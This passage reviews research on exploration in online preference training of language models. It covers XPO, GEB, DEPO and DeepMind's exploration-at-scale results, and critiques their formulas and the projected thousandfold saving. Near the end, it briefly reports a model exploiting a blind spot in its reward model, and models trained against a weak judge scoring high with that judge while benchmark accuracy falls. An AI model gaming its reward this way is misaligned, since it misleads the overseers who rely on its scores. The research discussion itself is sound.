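The maximum runs over all policies, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The reward model is meant to give high scores to responses it has little data on, so that the policy generates them.

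Li and colleagues prove that training the reward model with a bonus for the best achievable value doesn't encourage exploration. The reward model can increase the bonus by adding the same number to every response's score. If two responses score 3 and 2, changing the scores to 103 and 102 raises the best achievable value by 100. The difference is still 1, so the Bradley-Terry loss and the best policy stay the same.

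The effect is worse with some other measures of distance. If the KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's responses. This average is largest when the policy is identical to the reference model, so the bonus penalizes moving away from the reference model, which the term in XPO rewards.

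XPO as implemented escapes this criticism because its final loss differs from the theoretical formula. Li and colleagues show that it meets their own definition of optimism, which requires

∂/∂π_ref (∂bonus / ∂π) < 0.

The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes up the probability of a response. The condition requires this push to be weaker for responses that the reference model gives more often. The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) framework includes XPO and many other bonuses that meet the condition. Two simple examples are the averages of −π(y|x) and 1/π(y|x) over the reference model's responses.

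The condition guarantees less than it seems to, because it compares responses that have the same probability under the current policy. At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so a response that is rare under one is also rare under the other. In the example with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, the initial pushes are:

| Bonus | A (60%) | B (39%) | C (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
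| XPO: −log π | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| GEB: −π | −0.6 | −0.39 | −0.01 |
| GEB: 1/π | −1.7 | −2.6 | −100 |

XPO's bonus has no effect until the comparisons have moved the policy, because it initially pushes all responses equally and equal pushes cancel out when the probabilities have to add up to 1. The bonus −π lowers the probability of common responses first, as intended. The bonus 1/π initially makes the rarest response even rarer, although all three bonuses meet the condition. In practice, Li and colleagues apply their bonuses only to rejected responses, so that preferred ones don't become less likely. This may prevent the formula's worst effects, but the theory then doesn't fully describe the method they tested.

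### Results with exploration bonuses

Li and colleagues trained two language models for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, used to label the comparisons. They tested plain DPO, three versions of GEB, and three earlier methods with exploration bonuses: XPO, SELM and VPO. The table shows win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
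|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0% | 74.3 to 75.0% |

The earlier bonuses beat plain DPO in three of the six comparisons and lost in the other three. All three versions of GEB beat plain DPO on both models, but only by 1 to 3 percentage points. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, two versions of GEB improved on it and one did slightly worse. These tests compare model quality after the same number of rounds, so they don't measure how many answers a bonus saves.

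Models trained with GEB produced more responses that were unlikely under the reference model, but the variety of their wording hardly changed. About 27% of the two-word sequences in a sample were distinct, with or without a bonus. A response can therefore be unlikely under the reference model without being worded very differently.

Exploration produced a larger and more convincing gain in mathematics than on general instructions, which the starting models could often answer well without exploring. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. This left about 12,000 problems for which correct answers were rare. They then gave each trained model 16 attempts at each problem from three mathematics tests and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. A program checked the answers, so the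 result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Plain DPO averaged 56.9%, and the three versions of GEB averaged 61.9 to 62.8%.

### Measuring what earlier answers have covered

XPO and GEB use the reference model's probabilities to estimate how unfamiliar a response is, but a response can be unlikely under that model even though people have already compared many like it. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures which kinds of comparison are missing from the preference data collected so far.

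Their method, DEPO, represents each response as a list of numbers. It takes the internal activations of a frozen copy of the language model, averages them over the words of the response, and compresses the result. If ψ is the difference between the lists for two responses, the uncertainty about their reward gap is

b = γ · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ),

where V is the information matrix of the past comparisons, as in optimal experimental design. If the past comparisons differed mainly in length, b is small for another pair that differs in length and large for a pair that differs in, say, politeness. The factor γ keeps the typical bonus about the same size throughout training.

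DEPO then adds a term to the DPO objective for each past comparison:

α · σ(β · log[π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] + b).

The response y′ came from a recent, periodically updated copy of the policy, and training tries to increase this term. It pushes the probability of y′ up more strongly where the slope of σ is steeper, and the slope is steepest at zero. Suppose training has made y′ much less likely, so that the first part of the sum is −2. Without the uncertainty term b, the slope is 0.105. With b = 2, the sum is zero and the slope is 0.25, so the push is more than twice as strong.

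This can help recover a response that training made unlikely after too few comparisons, which is the problem Zhang and colleagues set out to solve. But the effect reverses for a response whose probability hasn't changed, because the first part is then zero and raising b from 0 to 2 lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.105. The practical bonus therefore doesn't always push harder towards the most uncertain responses.

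Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier methods. They also prove a regret bound that depends on the comparisons the system actually collects, so it can be tighter than a worst-case bound. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features, as does most of the theory for robots.

Their measure of task difficulty also assumes that new comparisons keep providing some minimum coverage of every direction in the feature space. If a feature differs only when a response with a 0.1% chance appears, at most about 0.2% of comparisons between two random responses will include that difference. The guaranteed coverage is then tiny, and uncertainty about that feature may take a very long time to shrink. DEPO can keep such a response from disappearing after a few unlucky comparisons, but the model still has to generate it at least once.

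## How much human feedback can online exploration save at scale?

The language-model methods described so far saved between about a third and five-sixths of the answers. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a larger saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. In experiments with simulated answers, their algorithm, developed at Google DeepMind, matched a conventional one with less than a tenth of the answers. Extrapolating from these results, they project that with a million answers it would match a conventional one with a billion.

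### The 2024 experiment: learning only the reward

The work grew out of an experiment in which the language model never changed. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Nano, a small Google model, write 100 responses to each prompt. A selection rule picked two responses, a simulated person chose between them, and a reward model learned from the choice. To test the reward model, they used it to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and measured how often the simulated person preferred that pick to a single response from Gemini Nano.

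Random pairs did worst. The most effective rule, double Thompson sampling, favours responses that are likely to be best, and it needed only about a tenth as many queries to match the level random pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax, which favours the most uncertain pair, did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect it kept selecting responses already known to be poor.

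All the learning curves seemed to level off eventually, which the paper attributes to the reward model's limited capacity. The approach also takes a lot of computation to use, because a chatbot built this way would have to generate 100 responses for every one it showed.

### One round of the 2026 algorithm

The newer system trains the language model as well. It starts from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that has learned to follow instructions but has had no preference training. Each round uses 64 prompts:

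1. The current model writes sixteen responses to each prompt. It draws every token (a word or part of a word) from the five most likely ones.
2. For each prompt, the system examines all 120 possible pairs and sends the simulator the one whose predicted winner varies most across 100 ensemble members.
3. The reward model learns from the 64 choices.
4. The language model learns from the reward model's predictions about two pairs per prompt: the pair in the query, and the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.
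5. A second batch of 64 prompts gives the language model further training without any new choices.

At this rate, 20,000 choices take about 312 rounds.

The selection rule in step 2 is infomax, which did worse in the 2024 comparison. It may work better here because the language model keeps improving, so fewer of the sixteen responses are too poor to be worth asking about. Asghari and colleagues don't report a comparison with double Thompson sampling.

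Step 4 may matter just as much. The 2026 algorithm requests feedback on uncertain pairs, which are useful for training the reward model. But it also gives the language model wide-gap pairs, which need no feedback and are like those that worked well for Melikidze and colleagues. When Asghari and colleagues updated the language model without a reward model, the results were somewhat better than with the conventional method but much worse than with a reward model.

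### Epistemic neural networks

The ensemble is part of an epistemic neural network, a network with an extra input Z that selects one of many plausible predictions.

In this reward model, the Gemma network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and small networks called heads turn that list into a score. Z = 0 gives the ordinary reward estimate. For each Z from 1 to 100, two more heads contribute to the score: the prior network, whose random weights never change, and the differential network, which learns from the choices.

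The prior networks keep the ensemble members from agreeing too early. Suppose two members' prior networks contribute reward gaps of 0.4 and −0.3 for one pair of responses. If many answers about similar pairs indicate a gap of 1, the learned parts will move to 0.6 and 1.3, and both members will predict 1. For an unfamiliar pair, the learned parts have not been trained to cancel the random ones, so the members still disagree. This is one way to avoid the nearly identical reward models that Driss and colleagues found in robot ensembles.

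The extra heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters. However, the members share the same Gemma network and differ only in the heads applied to its output. If that network represents a correct proof and a subtly wrong one by almost the same numbers, all 100 members will give them similar scores, and the system won't request human feedback on the pair. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

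In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Before the reward model had been trained on any choices, its heads disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about "positive" and "Neutral". Because the heads had no preference data to learn from yet, their disagreement must have reflected how differently the Gemma network represented the two responses. Early on, the rule therefore mainly selects pairs that differ in meaning.

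### The small positive term

The language model learns by a variant of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. For a response Y compared with another response Y′, the training signal is

signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2 + ε.

A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a running average of its recent weights. Asghari and colleagues call the small constant ε an affirmative nudge.

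Suppose the reward model gives Y an 80% chance of beating Y′. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so without the nudge the signals are +0.3 for Y and −0.3 for Y′. A nudge of ε = 0.05 raises them to +0.35 and −0.25.

Without the nudge, the model improved for a while during online training and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues could avoid the collapse by lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model, but both fixes gave worse results than the nudge.

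They don't explain why such a small term has this effect. In the simplest form of REINFORCE, adding a constant to every signal makes no difference on average, because the upward pushes on everything the model writes cancel out. Here they don't fully cancel, partly because the model samples only from its five most likely tokens. If those five have a total probability of 90%, a token with a probability of 45% appears in 50% of the samples, so on balance the nudge makes it more likely. Tokens outside the top five never appear, so the nudge makes them less likely. It may therefore keep probability from shifting to text that the model would hardly ever write and nobody has judged.

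*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a similar collapse in GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The collapse came after training suppressed low-scoring responses too strongly. The comparison is loose because GRPO in that paper was trained repeatedly on old responses, while Asghari and colleagues' system keeps generating new ones.

Online training carries another danger, which the nudge is not designed to address. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how a language model can exploit a blind spot in its reward model, and how retraining the reward model on the resulting responses then reinforces the error. In the paper's small-scale tests, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people want. A 9-billion-parameter reward model may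 well be too simple to represent a person's preferences, but the simulator in Asghari and colleagues' tests would at least expose this kind of failure, because it scores responses independently of the learned reward.

### How much of the gain comes from exploration?

The paper compares four ways of training, or arms, which use reward models and language models of about the same size.

| Arm | Who writes the responses | When the models learn | Pair in each query |
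|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting model | once, after all the choices | random |
| Periodic | a model renewed every 25,600 choices | from scratch at each renewal | random |
| Online | the current model | after every 64 choices | random |
| Online with exploration | the current model | after every 64 choices | most uncertain |

Performance is the win rate against the starting model, calculated as the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained model's response on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, online training with exploration matched offline training with 200,000. If each choice took a person one minute, that would save about 3,000 hours.

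This gain is the gain from online updating multiplied by the gain from exploration. For example, if plain online training needed 60,000 choices to reach the same win rate, online updating would account for a factor of 3.3 and exploration for a factor of 3. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates but state only the combined gain. According to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the curves show that periodic and plain online training both help but don't close the gap.

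The online arms differ from the offline arm in more than timing. They also have the nudge, and their language models train on the best and worst of sixteen responses, while the offline model trains on random pairs. An offline method with these improvements might need fewer than 200,000 choices. However, the offline arm benefits from being able to keep its best checkpoint, judged on a separate set of 1,000 prompts.

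Comparing the online arms with and without exploration is a cleaner test of exploration. They differ mainly in the selection rule and the size of the reward model's head, and a larger head did not help the other arms. But the pair in each query also trains the language model, so the rule could help by improving either the reward model or the language model.

The periodic arm provides little evidence about the headline comparison. At 20,000 choices, it is still collecting its first 25,600 from the starting model, so it has not yet used responses from an updated model. A shorter period would make it a stronger baseline, although retraining from scratch more often takes more computation.

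### From tenfold to a thousandfold

To project the gain, Asghari and colleagues fitted the same formula to the offline curve and the exploration curve:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b).

Here w is the win rate after n choices. At n = a, the win rate is 50%, so the trained model is only as good as the starting model. The exponent b sets how quickly the loss rate falls as n grows. With b = 0.1, ten times as many choices reduce the loss rate by about 21%.

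Write N for the number of offline choices that give the same win rate as n choices with exploration. Setting the two formulas equal gives

N = a_offline · (n / a_exploration)^ρ, where ρ = b_exploration / b_offline.

The gain N/n therefore grows in proportion to n^(ρ−1). It rises from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at one million, so it becomes 100 times larger while n becomes 50 times larger:

100 = 50^(ρ−1), so ρ = 1 + log 100 / log 50 ≈ 2.18.

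The projection implies that the exploration curve's exponent is about 2.2 times the offline curve's. Because ρ is an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The next table keeps the gain at 20,000 choices fixed at 10.

| Ratio of exponents, ρ | Gain at one million choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3,500 |

A ratio 10% lower than 2.18 would give a gain of about 430, and one 10% higher would give about 2,300.

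The projection also extrapolates much further for offline training than for exploration. The training set has 200,000 prompts, with one choice for each. A million choices with exploration would be five times that many, but the billion offline choices needed to match them would be 5,000 times as many. The thousandfold figure is therefore largely a prediction about how slowly offline training would improve at a scale nobody is likely to try.

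A nearly flat offline curve also makes the gain sound larger than the difference in quality, because "1,000 times" is how much more feedback offline training would need to catch up. Suppose both methods have a 70% win rate at the measured point, with exponents of 0.1 for offline training and 0.218 for exploration. With a million choices each, offline training would reach about 74% and exploration about 87%, which would be a substantial improvement.

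The formula can't hold indefinitely either, since it lets the win rate approach 100%. On some prompts, such as the one about the drinking-water comment, the starting model may already give the best possible answer, and then no response can win more than half the time. If this were true of 20% of prompts, the highest possible win rate would be 90%. The levelling-off in the 2024 experiment is another reason for caution, although that system was more limited because its language model stayed fixed. The projected gain could be too large or too small. If exploration levelled off first, the gain would be smaller than projected, and if offline training levelled off at a lower win rate, no number of offline choices would be enough to match exploration.

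### One simulator for the answers and the scores

The simulated person is a reward model trained on real human choices and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma. Like B-Pref's Stochastic teacher, it chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which makes it more realistic than the judge Singhal and colleagues used for AERO. In the 2024 experiment, a simulator of the same kind gave the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time on average, about the rate expected if it picked one response 74% of the time and the other 26%.

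The simulator's mistakes are still unusually easy for the learning algorithm to handle, because they are independent of one another and follow the formula the algorithm assumes. The 2024 simulator agreed with people's actual choices in about 75% of held-out comparisons. Some of the remaining 25% must reflect disagreement between people, but some must be the simulator's own errors. An algorithm that learns the simulator's preferences faster will also learn those errors faster.

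The tests can't reveal such errors, because the same simulator also calculates the win rates. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), language models trained with a weak judge often won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 percentage points. A simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro should be much harder to exploit. But Asghari and colleagues report no benchmark scores, only win rates and a few examples, including a word problem that the exploration model solves and the offline model gets wrong.

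Online training would also change how a laboratory collects feedback. The system needs 64 choices before it can start the next round, so 20,000 choices require about 312 deliveries, one after another. If each delivery took six weeks, which Lambert gives as typical, collecting them all would take 36 years. The method therefore needs labellers who answer within minutes, or users who compare responses in a live product.

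### Independent evidence

There seems to be no published replication and no test of the full method with people. Replication would be difficult because the prompts come from an internal Google collection, and Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. They also developed all four arms by trial and error. A laboratory working with real people would have to pay for the answers used in that development, and the tenfold figure does not include those answers.

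The closest evidence comes from experiments that compare carefully selected pairs with random pairs when both methods are online. These experiments provide evidence about exploration's share of the gain, not the total gain.

AERO's results look encouraging by the same measure, the number of queries each method needs to reach a given win rate. On AlpacaEval 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 13.6% after 6,800 queries with AERO and 12.9% after 64,000 with online DPO. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% after 6,600 queries with AERO and 40.5% after 38,400 with online DPO. Online DPO therefore used about nine times as many queries with the smaller model and six times as many with the larger one. A separate model judged the responses, but these are single runs, and online DPO improved so slowly that a difference of one percentage point in win rate can greatly change these ratios.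 AERO also trains on its own predicted labels, so the saving can't be credited entirely to better questions.

Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from a selection rule that picks the prompts on which the language model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied DPO reward. They tested it on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with judges ranging from a small classifier to GPT-5. The rule had no consistent advantage in win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was stability. When they trained Gemma 2B to be harmless, the model lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs, but not in runs with selected pairs.

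Oh and colleagues tested one rule, without a reward-model ensemble, and used DPO, so their result doesn't directly contradict DeepMind's. They suggest that a capable language model already writes responses so varied and relevant that random pairs are informative enough. If so, exploration may help less as the starting model improves, and the tenfold saving might not carry over to models much stronger than a 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

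A fairly small first test with people could collect 20,000 choices for each of three arms (offline, online, and online with exploration). At a minute per choice, this would take about 1,000 hours, plus the time for other people to judge the trained models. The test would show whether exploration still improves on plain online training when people make the choices. It couldn't confirm the factor of ten, which would require an offline arm with 200,000 choices.
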